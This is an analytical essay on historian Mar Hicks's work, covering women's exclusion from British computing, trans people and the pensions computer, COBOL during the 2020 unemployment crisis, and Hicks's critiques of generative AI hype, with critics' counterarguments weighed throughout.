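# Mar Hicks on AI hype, existential risk and the history of computing

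## Women's work and the decline of British computing: the 2017 book

Mar Hicks is an American historian of technology who studies how computing has changed work, and who gains and loses by it. They are an associate professor at the University of Virginia's School of Data Science. The university's profile *Mar Hicks* lists a history degree from Harvard, a doctorate from Duke and an earlier post at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Data & Society's notice for a 2017 talk, *Why Should We Care About the Failure of The British Computing Industry?*, says Hicks worked as a UNIX systems administrator before entering academia. Most of Hicks's colleagues in that job were men, but the supervisors were all women of an older generation, who told Hicks that the field had once had more women in it. Illinois Tech Magazine's *The Fall of a Technology Empire* (2017) traces Hicks's research to that remark.

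The 2017 book that made Hicks's name is about punched cards, pay scales and the British civil service. Since 2023 Hicks has used their historical work to dispute AI companies' claims. In the wider debate about AI, AI hype means claims about what AI can or will do that go beyond the evidence and help to sell it or raise money for it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

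In *Programmed Inequality* (MIT Press, 2017), Hicks argues that Britain led the world in electronic computing in 1944 but had almost no computer industry left by 1974, and that a main reason was its treatment of the women who knew how to run the machines. Hicks made the same case more briefly in two 2018 articles, *How to Kill Your Tech Industry* in the magazine Logic and *When Winning Is Losing* in IEEE Computer. Hicks's website lists five prizes that the book won, including the Society for the History of Technology's Sally Hacker Prize and the American Historical Association's Herbert Baxter Adams Prize.

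Hicks told Gilbey (2017), who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education, that they originally planned to find out why a field full of women had become one that people identify with men, perhaps with a comparison to the United States. Research in the British National Archives led, "to my surprise", to the collapse of British computing.

Most of the evidence comes from the employer's side, in civil service files, the records of nationalised industries such as the post office and the coal board, and the papers of computer companies. Hicks added trade union records, interviews with people who had run the machines, and the manufacturers' advertisements and staff magazines. The employers' files are good evidence of what officials paid, whom they hired and what reasons they gave one another. A small number of interviews can show what the work was like, though not how common any one career was.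 The advertisements mainly show what manufacturers thought would persuade a manager to buy. *Britain's Sexist Campaign to Sell Computers*, an extract adapted from the book, describes an advertisement for a small office computer called SUSIE. According to the advertisement, a typist could operate the machine and the buyer would need no highly paid programmers, but it came with a 130-page programming manual.

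### From codebreaking to the machine grades

The story starts at Bletchley Park, the secret wartime codebreaking centre, where Colossus, the first programmable electronic digital computer, arrived in early 1944. Most of its operators were young women from the WRNS, the naval auxiliary service. *Compiling Inequalities* (Hicks 2009), the doctoral dissertation behind the book, reports that in April 1945 the section working on the German cipher known as Tunny had 325 staff, of whom 273 belonged to the WRNS and only 24 were cryptographers or administrators. The recruits trained for two weeks in binary arithmetic, the teleprinter alphabet and the workings of the machines. Eventually they chose the settings for a run themselves and repaired minor faults. The section's official history, secret until 2000, credited several of them with ability in cryptographic work, but none became a cryptanalyst.

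At the end of the war the government dismissed these women and had all but a few of the machines broken up. The Official Secrets Act bound everyone to secrecy, so none of the women could tell later employers what they had done.

It would be easy to read this as a wartime exception. Hicks thinks it was closer to the rule. British offices had been giving their typewriters, calculating machines and punched-card equipment to young women since the late nineteenth century, because managers regarded machine work as a kind of manual labour that needed little thought. Women made up 2.7 per cent of clerks in 1881 and more than 46 per cent in 1921. This was feminised labour: work assigned mainly to women and, for that reason, ranked and paid as low-skilled. Hicks's own family supplies an American case. Their mother became a programmer after a university pushed her out of its graduate astronomy programme,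 on the grounds that her place should have gone to a man. (The story comes from *When Winning Is Losing*, in a passage quoted by McLellan (2019), in *Why the Nation That Invented the Computer Lost Its Lead*.)

High turnover kept this workforce cheap, and the marriage bar, which required women in the civil service to resign when they married, helped keep turnover high. Those who came back did so as temporary clerks on the lowest grade. The government suspended the bar during the war and abolished it in 1946, under pressure from married women who had served. The committee that recommended abolition was uneasy about it. It described the civil service as a pyramid with a very broad base of routine work, and said most of the women in that base never competed for promotion because they left to marry. The committee worried that if they stayed, too many people would compete for too few posts, and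 the men might "violently" resent it.

A decade after the marriage bar was abolished, most women still followed custom and left the civil service when they married. Hicks opens *How to Kill Your Tech Industry* with a 1965 party for a computer worker in her twenties who was retiring to get married. She wore a bridal train made of punched paper tape. British employers were scrambling at the time to find people with her skills.

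In 1948, two years after the marriage bar ended, the government created a separate job class, the machine grades, for the people who ran its calculating, punched-card and accounting machines. A woman entered as a machine assistant, became a machine operator in her mid-twenties and could reach senior machine operator by about thirty, after which she could expect no further promotion or pay rises. Moving across to better clerical work was almost impossible. Hicks calls the process deskilling, which means reorganising or relabelling work so that employers treat it, and pay for it, as needing less skill. The government's own files suggest that much of this was relabelling. In 1945 the Treasury had asked departments whether it should test recruits for manual dexterity. It was surprised to learn that girls from the academic grammar schools made the best operators. One official wrote that this seemed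 to disprove the theory that the work was inferior, but the government still put the operators in a lower job class.

Gilbey cites figures from the book showing that in 1953 a male senior machine operator earned between £460 and £570 a year, while a woman with the same skills and duties earned between £385 and £460.

After decades of campaigning, the government conceded equal pay to women in the public sector in 1954, but it left out the machine grades. Equal pay meant raising the women's rate for a job to the men's rate. So few men worked in the machine grades that the men's rate existed on paper but hardly ever applied. Officials therefore treated the women's rate as the market rate for the work and saw no reason to raise it. Megan Finn, in her review of *Programmed Inequality*, writes that these women had no men in their class to be equal to. Officials came to call the machine grades the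 "excluded grades", and so many women worked in them that most women in government gained nothing from the reform.

Cost was also part of the motive. Estimates in the late 1940s put the cost of equal pay at between £13 million and £25 million a year, which Hicks calculates was barely more than one per cent of the civil service budget. In saving this money, officials had established machine work as badly paid and without prospects, for men as well as women, just before they needed to attract many more people to it. They do not seem to have foreseen this problem.

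### Men in charge, and too few of them

A woman at a major government computing centre spent 1959 programming, operating and testing its computers. A report described her as having "a good brain and a special flair" for the work. She also trained two new recruits, both men, who had no experience with the computers. The men then moved up into management, and she became an assistant below them. Hicks uses the case to introduce what happened across the public sector in the following decade.

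Computers gained prestige over that decade, though the tasks changed little. They now handled the calculations behind taxation and the welfare state, and were beginning to control the electricity supply. The Labour government that took office in 1964 set up a Ministry of Technology and counted on computing to modernise the economy. Senior officials concluded that the people running such systems should be future managers. Because women were not supposed to manage men, the officials considered the existing staff unsuitable. Hicks writes in the book that the change "had little to do with talent and everything to do with prestige", a line that Finn quotes.

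Recruiting for the plan proved difficult. Ambitious young men saw computing as a backwater still associated with the typing pool. Employers spent heavily on training such men, but most left for other work within a year. Officials lowered the technical standard for entry and still could not fill the posts.

Women who could have filled these jobs were easy to find. Stephanie Shirley had worked at Dollis Hill, the government research station that built Colossus, where she was repeatedly refused promotion. She learned that some of the men on the board were resigning rather than consider her case. In 1962 she founded a software company, Freelance Programmers, and recruited women who had left computing to marry or have children. They worked from home, writing code on paper. When contracts were slow to come, she began signing her letters "Steve". Her programmers wrote the software for Concorde's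 flight recorder under Ann Moffatt, who led the team from her own house and later managed more than 300 home-based programmers. The government was also a client, contracting for the kind of skill that it would not promote on its own staff.

The government could not find enough of the staff it wanted, so it turned to mainframes, large central computers that a small team could control from one place. In 1968, on the advice of the Minister of Technology, it pushed the largest surviving British manufacturers to merge into International Computers Limited (ICL) and ordered the new company to produce a range of very large machines. ICL delivered them in the mid-1970s, when customers were turning to smaller, more decentralized systems. According to Hicks's *How to Kill Your Tech Industry*, neither the government nor anyone else wanted the machines by then. The government withdrew the support it had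 promised, which destroyed what remained of the industry. The Japanese company Fujitsu later bought ICL.

### The dispute over the cause

Hicks makes two claims, and the evidence for the first is much stronger. The first is that the British state classed and paid women below men who did the same work, and passed them over when that work became important. Officials recorded this in pay scales, circulars and committee reports, and Hicks's critics don't dispute it. They object more to the second claim, that this treatment caused the decline of the British computer industry.

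The bluntest of these critics is the LEO Computers Society, which preserves the history of LEO, the office computer that the Lyons tea-shop company brought into use in 1951. In its notice of the book, the society praises the research as thorough and often fascinating but calls the hypothesis in the title "at best dubious". It gives no reasons, so this is the opinion of people who know the industry well rather than a refutation. Some reasons for doubt are in Hicks's own work.

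Discrimination surely made the shortage of computer staff worse, but Hicks also reports that the civil service could not match the salaries these staff could earn elsewhere, so some shortage was likely anyway. The shortage gave officials one motive for centralising. They also expected mainframes to give them tighter control over the bureaucracy, and ministers hoped that one large British firm could compete with the American company IBM. Officials might have wanted the merger even if the civil service had been fully staffed.

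In *How to Kill Your Tech Industry*, Hicks describes a strike by women punch operators that halted work on the new value added tax, then moves straight to the decision to centralise. But Britain introduced that tax in 1973, five years after the merger that created ICL. The strike is good evidence of how much the state depended on some of its lowest-paid staff, but it cannot have helped to bring about the merger. The trade figures are also evidence of earlier trouble. Britain's deficit in computer hardware rose from £27 million in 1968 to nearly £40 million in 1969, years before ICL had its new range to sell.

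Older histories explain the decline without much reference to the workforce. Sumner's (2010) guide to the literature, *History of Computing in the UK*, summarises John Hendry's 1989 study of government policy, which concluded that national attempts to redirect commercial manufacturers were largely unworkable. On that view, the merger was a bad idea no matter who ran the government's machines. Sumner's measured entry on Hicks's dissertation describes the state's rigid attitude to gender as "a factor" in Britain's relative decline.

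Hamilton (1997), in *Continuous Path*, poses a harder problem for Hicks, I think, although he wrote twenty years before the book appeared.

Hamilton's doctoral thesis at the University of Warwick covers the minicomputer, the smaller, cheaper machine that undercut the mainframe. Several British firms built minicomputers, and the Ministry of Technology was responsible for promoting them, but American machines were more competitive and dominated the market by the mid-1970s. Hamilton blames ineffectual government involvement and the British firms' organisational cultures. If British companies also lost in the part of the market that was growing, the state's preference for mainframes cannot fully explain the industry's decline.

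McLellan, writing on the blog of the chip-design software company Cadence, accepts that employers discriminated but doubts that Britain ever had much of a lead. He points out that Colossus was a codebreaking machine and that the decision to keep it secret pushed men as well as women out of the field, while the Americans who built the ENIAC computer ran seminars on it. This is a fair account of Britain's slow start, but it does less to explain the 1960s, because by then Britain had been using computers in business for a decade.

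Employers in the United States discriminated in similar ways, yet the American industry went on to dominate the world. Hicks answers in Illinois Tech Magazine that Britain had a far smaller labour force to protect it from the results of its bad decisions, and that the United States also lost the talent of black women and men whom it never used. This is plausible, but it partly supports the rival view, because it makes the size of the country part of the cause.

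Hicks makes a stronger claim in the book and the Logic article than in the dissertation. The dissertation attributes the decline to "multiple factors", including American competition, the failure to find a world market for British machines and misjudgement of what the public sector needed. Among these, Hicks calls labour problems "a critical, and unrecognized, stumbling block". The book concludes, as Finn quotes it, that the state's actions "destroyed the British computer industry", and in the Logic article Hicks attributes the collapse to a labour shortage caused by sexism. When Gilbey asked whether readers would accept the argument, Hicks replied that it took no liberties with the facts, and that some people might resist it because it was depressing.

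The dissertation's version is the easiest to defend. It fits the evidence that the government damaged its own computing projects by driving out trained staff, and it adds a cause that earlier historians had mostly missed. Hamilton unintentionally supports it by warning against judging a country's computing only by whether its manufacturers dominate the world market, since widespread use of computers can matter more than building them at home. By that measure, the waste of skilled operators was a serious loss, whatever happened to ICL. It is much less certain that ICL would have survived competition from IBM if those women had stayed. Testing that would require comparing Britain with countries that faced the same American competition but treated their women programmers differently, and Hicks's evidence comes almost entirely from Britain.

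## From British history to present-day technology, 2018 to 2022

Data & Society advertised Hicks's 2017 talk on the British computer industry as offering lessons for "all postindustrial superpowers". Over the next few years, Hicks argued more generally that computer systems often preserve existing hierarchies while the people who sell them promise a revolution. In *Burn It All*, a review of a book that Hicks co-edited in 2021, Loeb quotes Hicks's plainest statement of this view, that the computer revolution "left social and political hierarchies untouched, at times even strengthening them".

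Loeb points out that many scholars had reached a similar view by the 1980s. Hicks's contribution was to examine particular systems and the officials who ran them, beginning with the system that held Britain's pension records.

### Transgender Britons and the pensions computer

In January 1958 British newspapers reported that Jonathan Ferguson, a technical writer at the Ministry of Supply, had officially changed sex and would get a pay rise. Ferguson, who had flown supply planes during the war, kept doing the same work, but his employer moved him into a different job category at a man's salary. The Treasury was anxious not to say anything that might lead him to claim the male rate for his earlier years. At about the same time, the Admiralty advised a trans woman on its staff to delay official recognition until at least January 1960, because equal pay was coming and she would take a large pay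 cut if she didn't wait.

*Hacking the Cis-tem* (Hicks, 2019) starts with these two civil servants and moves on to a much larger group, the trans people who needed the state's paperwork to work at all. Every worker had a National Insurance card showing their name and gender, and employers had to see it. A trans person whose card did not match how they lived could become almost unemployable. From 1954, trans people wrote to the Ministry of Pensions and National Insurance asking it to correct their cards, and hundreds had done so by the 1970s.

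The ministry often agreed, but because the government did not accept that anyone could change sex, applicants had to find witnesses, usually including a doctor, who would swear that their birth certificate had been wrong from the start. Officials tried this even for the Admiralty employee, who had two biological children with her wife. Applicants with jobs, especially white-collar ones, had a better chance. The ministry also kept handwritten lists of applicants and shared them with the government's medical officers, who wanted them for research. Still, one senior official recommended "a lenient and sympathetic attitude" to the cards.

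In 1962 the ministry began using a large mainframe, the EMIDEC 2400, for a new pension scheme covering more than 32 million accounts. The changeover was slow, and in the mid-1960s staff were still paying most pensioners from ledger books. By the mid-1970s the ministry had reversed its policy on the cards. An official wrote in a handwritten memo that a card must carry the holder's original name and title. Employers now needed only the National Insurance number, so the official saw no practical need for a corrected card. The official also worried that a corrected card might encourage its holder to think the department accepted the change of sex, and to claim benefits on that basis. Hicks points out that officials were contradicting themselves by treating the card as both too unimportant and too powerful to change.

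Although the computer system supposedly had no need to classify trans people, each known trans person's account carried an indicator that made it fail a "compatibility check". The account then left automatic processing for a special section, where staff handled it partly or wholly by hand. According to Hicks, this was not technically necessary. Officials had already written instructions for "run of the mill" cases, and programmers could have built those into the system. Hicks therefore calls it an early example of algorithmic bias, in which a computer system treats some groups of people systematically worse than others.

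The software developer Terence Eden admired the paper but offered a more innocent explanation for part of the design. Eden (2023), in *Some thoughts on "Hacking the Cis-tem"*, notes that when memory came in tens of kilobytes, it made sense to store male as 0 and female as 1 and leave no room for anything else. This explains the binary field but not the indicator, which took up storage of its own.

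The computer's role is harder to determine. Hicks writes in a related book chapter that the ministry "hid behind the strictures" of its computing systems. But the machine went into service more than a decade before the refusals that Hicks documents. In its form letter to applicants, the ministry instead cited the Social Security Act 1973. From April 1975 the state collected employees' contributions along with income tax, at rates that were mostly the same for men and women, and employers no longer had to see the cards. In the passages that Hicks quotes from the letter and the memo, officials do not mention the computer. Earnings-related contributions on this scale did depend on computers, so there is an indirect link between the computer and the refusals.

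Hicks also infers the purpose of the indicator from how it worked. The memo is direct evidence of hostility to correcting the cards. The special section may also have served to protect sensitive information, since the ministry already kept these files from junior staff for that reason. Hicks argues that manual handling made the ministry more likely to delay or deny benefits, but gives no count of such cases. The evidence that officials deliberately marked trans people as exceptions is strong, but there is less evidence of how this harmed them.

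### COBOL and the unemployment systems of 2020

In the spring of 2020 millions of Americans lost their jobs within weeks and applied for unemployment benefits. Websites crashed and phone lines jammed. Several state governments blamed COBOL, a programming language from the late 1950s that at least a dozen state systems still used. The governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew it. Reporters repeated this explanation. Michigan Public's *'COBOL Cowboys' Aim To Rescue Sluggish State Unemployment Systems* (2020) described a shortage of programmers who could work in this "pre-Internet coding language".

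In *Built to Last*, an article for Logic based partly on interviews with about a dozen programmers, Hicks (2020) argues that the states were wrong to blame COBOL. Scores of COBOL programmers offered to help, but the states did not accept. Later investigations in New Jersey traced the breakdowns to the website where people filed their claims, which ran on Java, a much newer language. The COBOL system that processed the claims had kept working.

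Hicks thinks COBOL was an easy target because programmers had looked down on it for decades. It began in 1959, when the computer scientist Mary Hawes called for a business language that would run on any manufacturer's machines. The committee that designed it wanted people to be able to read the code. For example, a line that calculates a social security payment is written "MULTIPLY EARNINGS BY TAXRATE GIVING SOCIAL-SECUR ROUNDED". Jean Sammet, COBOL's main architect, expected novices to write it and managers to read it. By 1970 it was the most widely used programming language in the world.

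Hicks argues that COBOL's readability counted against it. During the 1960s men were moving into a field that employers had seen as routine women's work. Many of them wanted people to regard it as a science, and a language that beginners could learn quickly did not help their case. Some of those men had learned COBOL from women such as Juliet Muro Oeffinger, one of Hicks's interviewees, who taught it to customers of the computer maker Honeywell. Another interviewee remarked that the language C dates from 1972 and nobody calls it dead. The comparison suggests that age alone does not explain COBOL's reputation, but it can't show how much gender contributed, because programmers also kept choosing C for new software.

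Hicks blames budget cuts for the weakness of the state systems. Old software needs people to fix faults, add features and connect it to newer systems. Hicks writes that states had laid off many of the programmers who did this and then told the public that those programmers had retired. This clearly parallels the British civil service, which saved money on the people who ran its computers and then found that it depended on them. To show that younger COBOL programmers exist, Hicks cites a Facebook group in which most members are between 25 and 35. This is weak evidence, because it reveals little about how many of them a state government could have hired, or at what salary.

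Later research makes Hicks's defence of COBOL look too broad, though the claim that "COBOL systems didn't actually break down" seems right for New Jersey. Navarrete (2025), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, compared states that processed claims in COBOL with states that had more modern systems. Card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more in the COBOL states. The latest draft, Navarrete (2026), reports that claimants in those states also faced a larger increase in administrative difficulties and waited longer for their money.

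These results don't show that the language itself was at fault. The states still using COBOL in this comparison were those that had not modernised, and a state that put off replacing its software may well have put off maintaining it too. Hicks's explanation would predict much the same pattern. A researcher would need to compare well-maintained COBOL systems with neglected ones to separate the two explanations. The language's reputation has not recovered. Larson (2026), in *Don't Inhale*, a column for WIRED, calls COBOL the asbestos of programming languages and cites a rough calculation that its inefficiencies cost the American economy $105 billion in 2020.

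### Your Computer Is on Fire

Hicks edited *Your Computer Is on Fire* (MIT Press, 2021) with three other historians, Thomas Mullaney, Benjamin Peters and Kavita Philip. The book has sixteen essays, plus introductions and conclusions by the editors. Its central claim, according to the publisher's description reproduced on the National Humanities Center's page for the book, is that inequality and bias in technology follow from the belief that technology can fix social problems, and are "not just minor bugs to be patched".

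Hicks wrote one of the two introductions to *Your Computer Is On Fire*, "When Did the Fire Start?", which is about warnings that people ignored before technological disasters. Hicks also wrote the chapter "Sexism Is a Feature, Not a Bug", which returns to the British women and draws a general conclusion from their story. In a review with the same title as the book, Harrison quotes Hicks as saying that "computing purposefully heightens power differences" and that those who commission and control the systems benefit.

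Several other contributors apply this kind of argument to AI. In "Your AI Is a Human", Sarah Roberts examines content moderation, the work of checking what users post on social media against a company's rules. She shows that people, often contractors, have done most of this work, though companies present much of it as automatic. She also shows that where software does take over, it depends on human judgments about what to flag. Like the women in the machine grades, the moderators do skilled work at low status and are invisible in the finished product. The number of people in this position has since become very large. In an August 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South Are "the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself"*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli puts the world's data workers at more than 160 million.

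Halcyon Lawrence's chapter, "Siri Disciplines", is about voice assistants that work best for people with a standard American accent. When a device mishears people, they have to change how they speak because the device does not adapt to them. "I must assimilate. I must code-switch," Lawrence said in the Mother Jones article *Hey Siri—Why Don't You Understand More People Like Me?*. She compares this to colonial powers imposing a standard language on the people they ruled. She also questions the assumption that the technology will inevitably become fairer as it improves.

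A study reported in Scientific American supports the complaint. It found that five speech-recognition programs from leading companies were roughly twice as likely to mistranscribe Black speakers as white speakers. Such errors are a nuisance for someone asking a phone about the weather, but they matter more when courts use these programs to transcribe recordings or prisons use them to detect aggression. Both examples come from IRL's *Lend Me Your Voice*, a podcast episode that features Lawrence. Soria et al. (2025), a study of English accents, still describes unequal recognition accuracy as a problem four years after Lawrence's chapter.

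Safiya Umoja Noble writes about data in "Your Robot Isn't Neutral". Police statistics record where officers went and whom they arrested, as well as where crimes took place. If officers patrol Black and low-income neighbourhoods more heavily, software trained on their records will treat that pattern as fact.

Hicks's word "purposefully" suits the pensions ministry, where a memo records what officials wanted, better than it suits these examples. A voice assistant can misunderstand Caribbean speakers without anyone intending it, if the company tests it only on the customers it has in mind and releases it once it works for them. The American unemployment systems, if Hicks is right about them, suffered from neglect. A more cautious claim covers all of these cases: computer systems tend to reproduce the priorities of the institutions that pay for them unless someone outside intervenes. Hicks comes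 close to this in the chapter, writing that the systems will go on working this way "without significant outside intervention" (quoted in strategy+business' *Best Business Books 2021*, 2021).

Even the cautious version of the claim should be stated as a tendency, because Hicks's own work includes an exception. By their account, COBOL made programming easier to enter, and several women held positions of authority in the group that created it. A collection of essays about harm also cannot show how often computers have weakened hierarchies, because its editors were not looking for such cases.

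Reviewers mostly liked the book. Kneese (2021), in *Chasing White Supremacy into Tech's Lairs*, called it the book that "tech critics and organizers have been waiting for" and praised its preference for case studies over broad declarations. The magazine strategy+business named it the best technology book of the year but objected that it offered no concrete recommendations for responsible technology policies. Maceviciute (2022), in *Your computer is on fire*, disagreed and found an agenda for improvement in the book. Both are partly right, because in the introduction Hicks asks readers to support workers, vote for regulation and protest against widespread harms, or back those who do, but doesn't specify what the regulation should require.

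## Generative AI and the claim that it is inevitable, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within a year schools, universities and employers were urging people to use generative AI, which produces text, images, code or sound on request. Hicks, who had just moved to the University of Virginia, applied the lesson of their book to the new tools in an October 2023 interview, the UVA School of Data Science's *Q&A* (2023). Hicks said that people are a key part of every technological system and that whole countries suffer when they overlook this. Some chief executives were betting that text generators could replace workers. Hicks thought the idea had little to do with efficiency and was "about maintaining a certain kind of power".

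Hicks also complained that the tools were inaccurate and biased, and that they consumed so much energy and water that even casual use might significantly damage the environment. The complaint about accuracy can become outdated as the tools improve, but the complaint about power would apply even to a tool that worked perfectly.

In the summer of 2024, Hicks and the historian Erik Linstrum ran an online conference called "Rethinking the Inevitability of AI". An inevitability claim is the assertion that a technology will spread whatever people decide, so resisting it is pointless. In the school's *Q&A* about the conference, Hicks recalled that in 2023 companies had in effect asked everyone to test an unfinished product, and that school districts and university administrators had passed the message on to teachers. Meanwhile, technology companies were missing their climate goals or publicly abandoning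 them. The university's Environmental Institute paid for the conference, and Hicks added a second day in December 2024 because so many people wanted to present work.

Hicks singled out a paper on Y2K by Zachary Loeb, the historian who had reviewed *Your Computer Is on Fire*. Y2K was the fear that older software, which stored years as two digits, would fail when 2000 arrived. Loeb argued that little went wrong because large numbers of programmers had spent the late 1990s repairing the software, though many people remember Y2K as a media scare. Hicks took this as a warning to people who assume that new technologies will work out in the end. It is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't suggest that AI's faults are permanent, since in Loeb's account enough skilled people worked on a dangerous fault to make it harmless.

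### How early adoption locks a technology in

Hicks set out the argument about inevitability most fully in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, a 2024 essay with David Gray Widder, an information scholar at the University of Texas at Austin. The essay starts with the people who sell a technology, the makers and investors who describe it as a necessary part of the future. Morgan Stanley called AI a $6 trillion opportunity, and the consultancy McKinsey, which sells advice to companies worried about falling behind, estimated gains of up to $4.4 trillion.

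Customers who believe that generative AI is inevitable rebuild their software and working routines around it, often before it works well. Each change makes it more expensive to go back, so even a poor product is more likely to stay. Historians call this path dependence. If Widder and Hicks are right, claiming that a technology is inevitable is a sales tactic that can help make the claim true.

Widder and Hicks's main historical comparison is with IBM. Its computers were expensive, but managers used to say that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. The company redesigned its customers' offices and routines to fit its machines, and Widder and Hicks think AI companies now want customers to adapt in the same way. They call the comparison "good, if partial". An important limit is that IBM was a recognised leader in office automation, so its success shows how a seller can get customers to reorganise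 themselves, but not how a bad product survives. A better example of that is in one of the essay's notes, which cites Halcyon Lawrence on speech recognition. Companies spread the technology widely while it still failed to recognise the speech of most of the world's English speakers.

Attempts to lock in a technology can also fail. Widder and Hicks mention blockchain, the metaverse and virtual-reality goggles, all of which companies promoted as indispensable, and the AI system Watson, which IBM sold to hospitals with poor results. The historian Thomas Haigh adds the example of voice assistants in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a 2025 column in Communications of the ACM. Amazon lost tens of billions of dollars on its Alexa devices, then fired thousands of workers and cut the product back to basic functions. These failures support the view that no technology is inevitable, and they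 also show that money and promotion aren't enough to entrench one. Widder and Hicks don't explain why some products last and others disappear.

There is some evidence that managers pushed generative AI on their staff. In *From Burnout to Balance*, a survey for the freelance marketplace Upwork, Monahan and Burlacu (2024) found that 39 per cent of companies required employees to use AI tools and another 46 per cent encouraged it. But they also report that most AI use seemed to begin with workers, so pressure from managers explains only part of the technology's spread.

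Near the end of the essay, Widder and Hicks ask whether the hype "was always meant to fail", and whether the aim was to make a profit and leave customers dependent on cloud companies before critics could catch up. They offer no evidence of such a plan, but their argument doesn't need one, because a customer who has moved everything to one supplier's cloud is dependent on it whatever the supplier intended.

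### The harms that outlast the hype

Widder and Hicks thought enthusiasm for generative AI was fading by mid-2024, but they expected the damage to last. They compared generative AI to radium and leaded petrol, whose health effects took decades of regulation to undo.

Their clearest example is carbon emissions. Microsoft had promised to remove more carbon than it emitted by 2030, but its emissions in 2023 were about 30 per cent higher than in 2020. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had set this "moonshot" before the explosion in AI and that the moon was now five times as far away. Google stopped claiming to be carbon-neutral and pushed back its own target. Plans to close American coal plants slowed by 40 per cent, as politicians and lobbyists cited the need to win the "AI war".

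Widder and Hicks expected some workers to lose part of their jobs and others to accept lower pay because of the threat, "however empty", that software might replace them. Illustrators were especially exposed because editors could choose cheap generated pictures over commissioned ones. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won some protection against AI in its contract, but Widder and Hicks call that protection meagre and say the issue distracted from the rest of the negotiations.

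The last harm is to the information commons, the shared stock of writing and images that people rely on. AI companies took vast amounts of this material to train their models, often in ways that appeared to violate copyright, and their products then filled the internet with unreliable text. Google's AI search summaries included advice to put glue in pizza and eat at least one small rock a day. A company can correct such errors, but the complaint about taking people's work without payment would remain, and it arguably becomes more serious as the products get better at competing with the people whose work trained them.

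### The deflating bubble

Widder and Hicks relied mainly on financiers to show that the bubble was deflating. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital had asked where the revenue was. Goldman Sachs's head of equity research said that AI was very expensive and could justify its cost only by solving complex problems, which it was not designed to do. Hicks was more careful in the interview about the conference, saying only that many people thought the bubble might be bursting.

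This has aged badly as a judgement on the technology. More than a billion people now use AI. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets complex new problems each year for the best school-age mathematicians. The cost objection is also weaker, because the price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply.

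Haigh helps to explain why the comparison with past bubbles misled people. He compares the AI of the 1970s to the 1990s with today's. Both were heavily hyped, and both applied the name AI to an arbitrary collection of technologies. But the older AI was mostly academic, relied on rules written by hand and rarely left the laboratory, because methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones. The newer AI is trained on masses of data, has private investors and was already widely used on the big technology companies' platforms. Haigh writes that its tools exceeded expectations in one application after another in the 2010s. Widder and Hicks end their essay by describing generative AI as part of "the ebb and flow of waves past", a description that fits the older AI much better.

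Haigh called language models "engines of bullshit" and doubted that a system choosing one word at a time would produce new ideas. That doubt is hard to sustain after the Olympiad proofs, but his point about money holds up better. American railways transformed the country, but European investors overbuilt them and J. P. Morgan bought the struggling lines cheaply. In 2000, Cisco was briefly the world's most valuable company. Investors were right that the internet mattered, but they paid far too much for the shares. AI companies could likewise be overpriced even though their products work. Sequoia's question about revenue is therefore a better argument that AI is a bubble than any complaint about what the models can do.

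### Productivity and errors

Widder and Hicks wrote that language models often fail to automate the work executives promised they would, and "often decrease employee productivity". They cited a Forbes article about Monahan and Burlacu's survey, in which 77 per cent of employees who used AI said it had decreased their productivity and added to their workload.

The full report adds the words "in at least one way". Employees mentioned spending more time checking AI output (39 per cent), learning to use the tools (23 per cent) and being asked to do more work (21 per cent). Someone who finished tasks twice as fast and then received more of them could have given the last answer. Only 625 of the 2,500 people surveyed were full-time employees, and the figure applies to those among them who used AI. Upwork also had an interest in the result, since it sells access to freelancers and the report recommends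 hiring them. The survey is reasonable evidence that AI had made many jobs more demanding, but it provides little evidence about whether people got less done overall.

By contrast, Upwork's *From Tools to Teammates Study* (2025), published a year later in the same research series, found that employees using AI reported being 40 per cent more productive on average. This figure is also self-reported and is no more reliable than the first. The study also found that 88 per cent of the workers who reported the largest gains also reported burnout, and that they were twice as likely as less productive users to consider quitting.

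Programmers' current practice is better evidence than either survey. They routinely hand work to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision. The general claim that language models can't automate the promised work is therefore out of date for much programming.

Writing code is only one part of making software that people want. Executives who treat a gain in coding as an equal gain in output are hyping the tools, even though the tools work.

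The essay's claim also remains defensible for whole occupations. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) chose software because AI is most advanced there, and they argue that even this profession has survived.

Widder and Hicks also wrote that the models' confident errors had no clear fix, because the models work by probability. In an example from his column, Haigh gave ChatGPT six altered versions of a well-known game-show puzzle, in which a contestant chooses among three doors and does better by switching. He changed a word or two each time so that switching no longer helped. In one version, the host had already revealed the car. ChatGPT recommended switching in all six.

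Widder and Hicks were right that such mistakes would persist, but they underestimated how much rarer they would become in newer models. Even a rare confident error matters in a hospital or a benefits office. Where a program can check the answer, as with formal proofs and much software, an unreliable model can still produce reliable work.

### Jobs and emissions

The forecast about labour has proved more accurate, though announced layoffs don't reliably show how much of the change is due to AI. The University of Sydney's *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (2026) describes how both companies announced large cuts in the spring of 2026 while investing heavily in AI. Analysts cited by The Next Web (2026) suspected that many companies blaming AI for job cuts were short of money or wanted to look modern. If so, AI hype is harming workers whether or not the software can do their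 jobs, much as Widder and Hicks expected.

If companies use AI as a reason to hire fewer beginners, they may have fewer experienced people later. The British government made a similar mistake when it drove out its trained computer staff and then could not replace them. It is too soon to know whether American employers will run short too, since capable AI could reduce the number of experienced people they need.

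The claim about climate does not depend on AI working badly, because carbon from a data centre stays in the atmosphere either way. A useful product may even lead to more emissions, because more people use it. But if AI works well, the case for accepting those emissions is harder to dismiss than it was when Widder and Hicks thought AI had brought little benefit.

Their comparison for Microsoft starts in 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot account for the whole increase, though Smith did name AI as the main reason for missing the goal. Company totals also can't support Hicks's 2023 remark about casual use, because they don't show how much energy a typical request uses, and Hicks gave no figure for that.

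### Whether hype is the right target

In April 2026 Hicks hosted a discussion at the University of Virginia, their own university, with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two of the best-known critics of AI hype. The university's *The AI Con* (2026) advertised the event as being about how to fight "Big Tech's Hype". Hanna had earlier commented on drafts of Hicks's essay with Widder.

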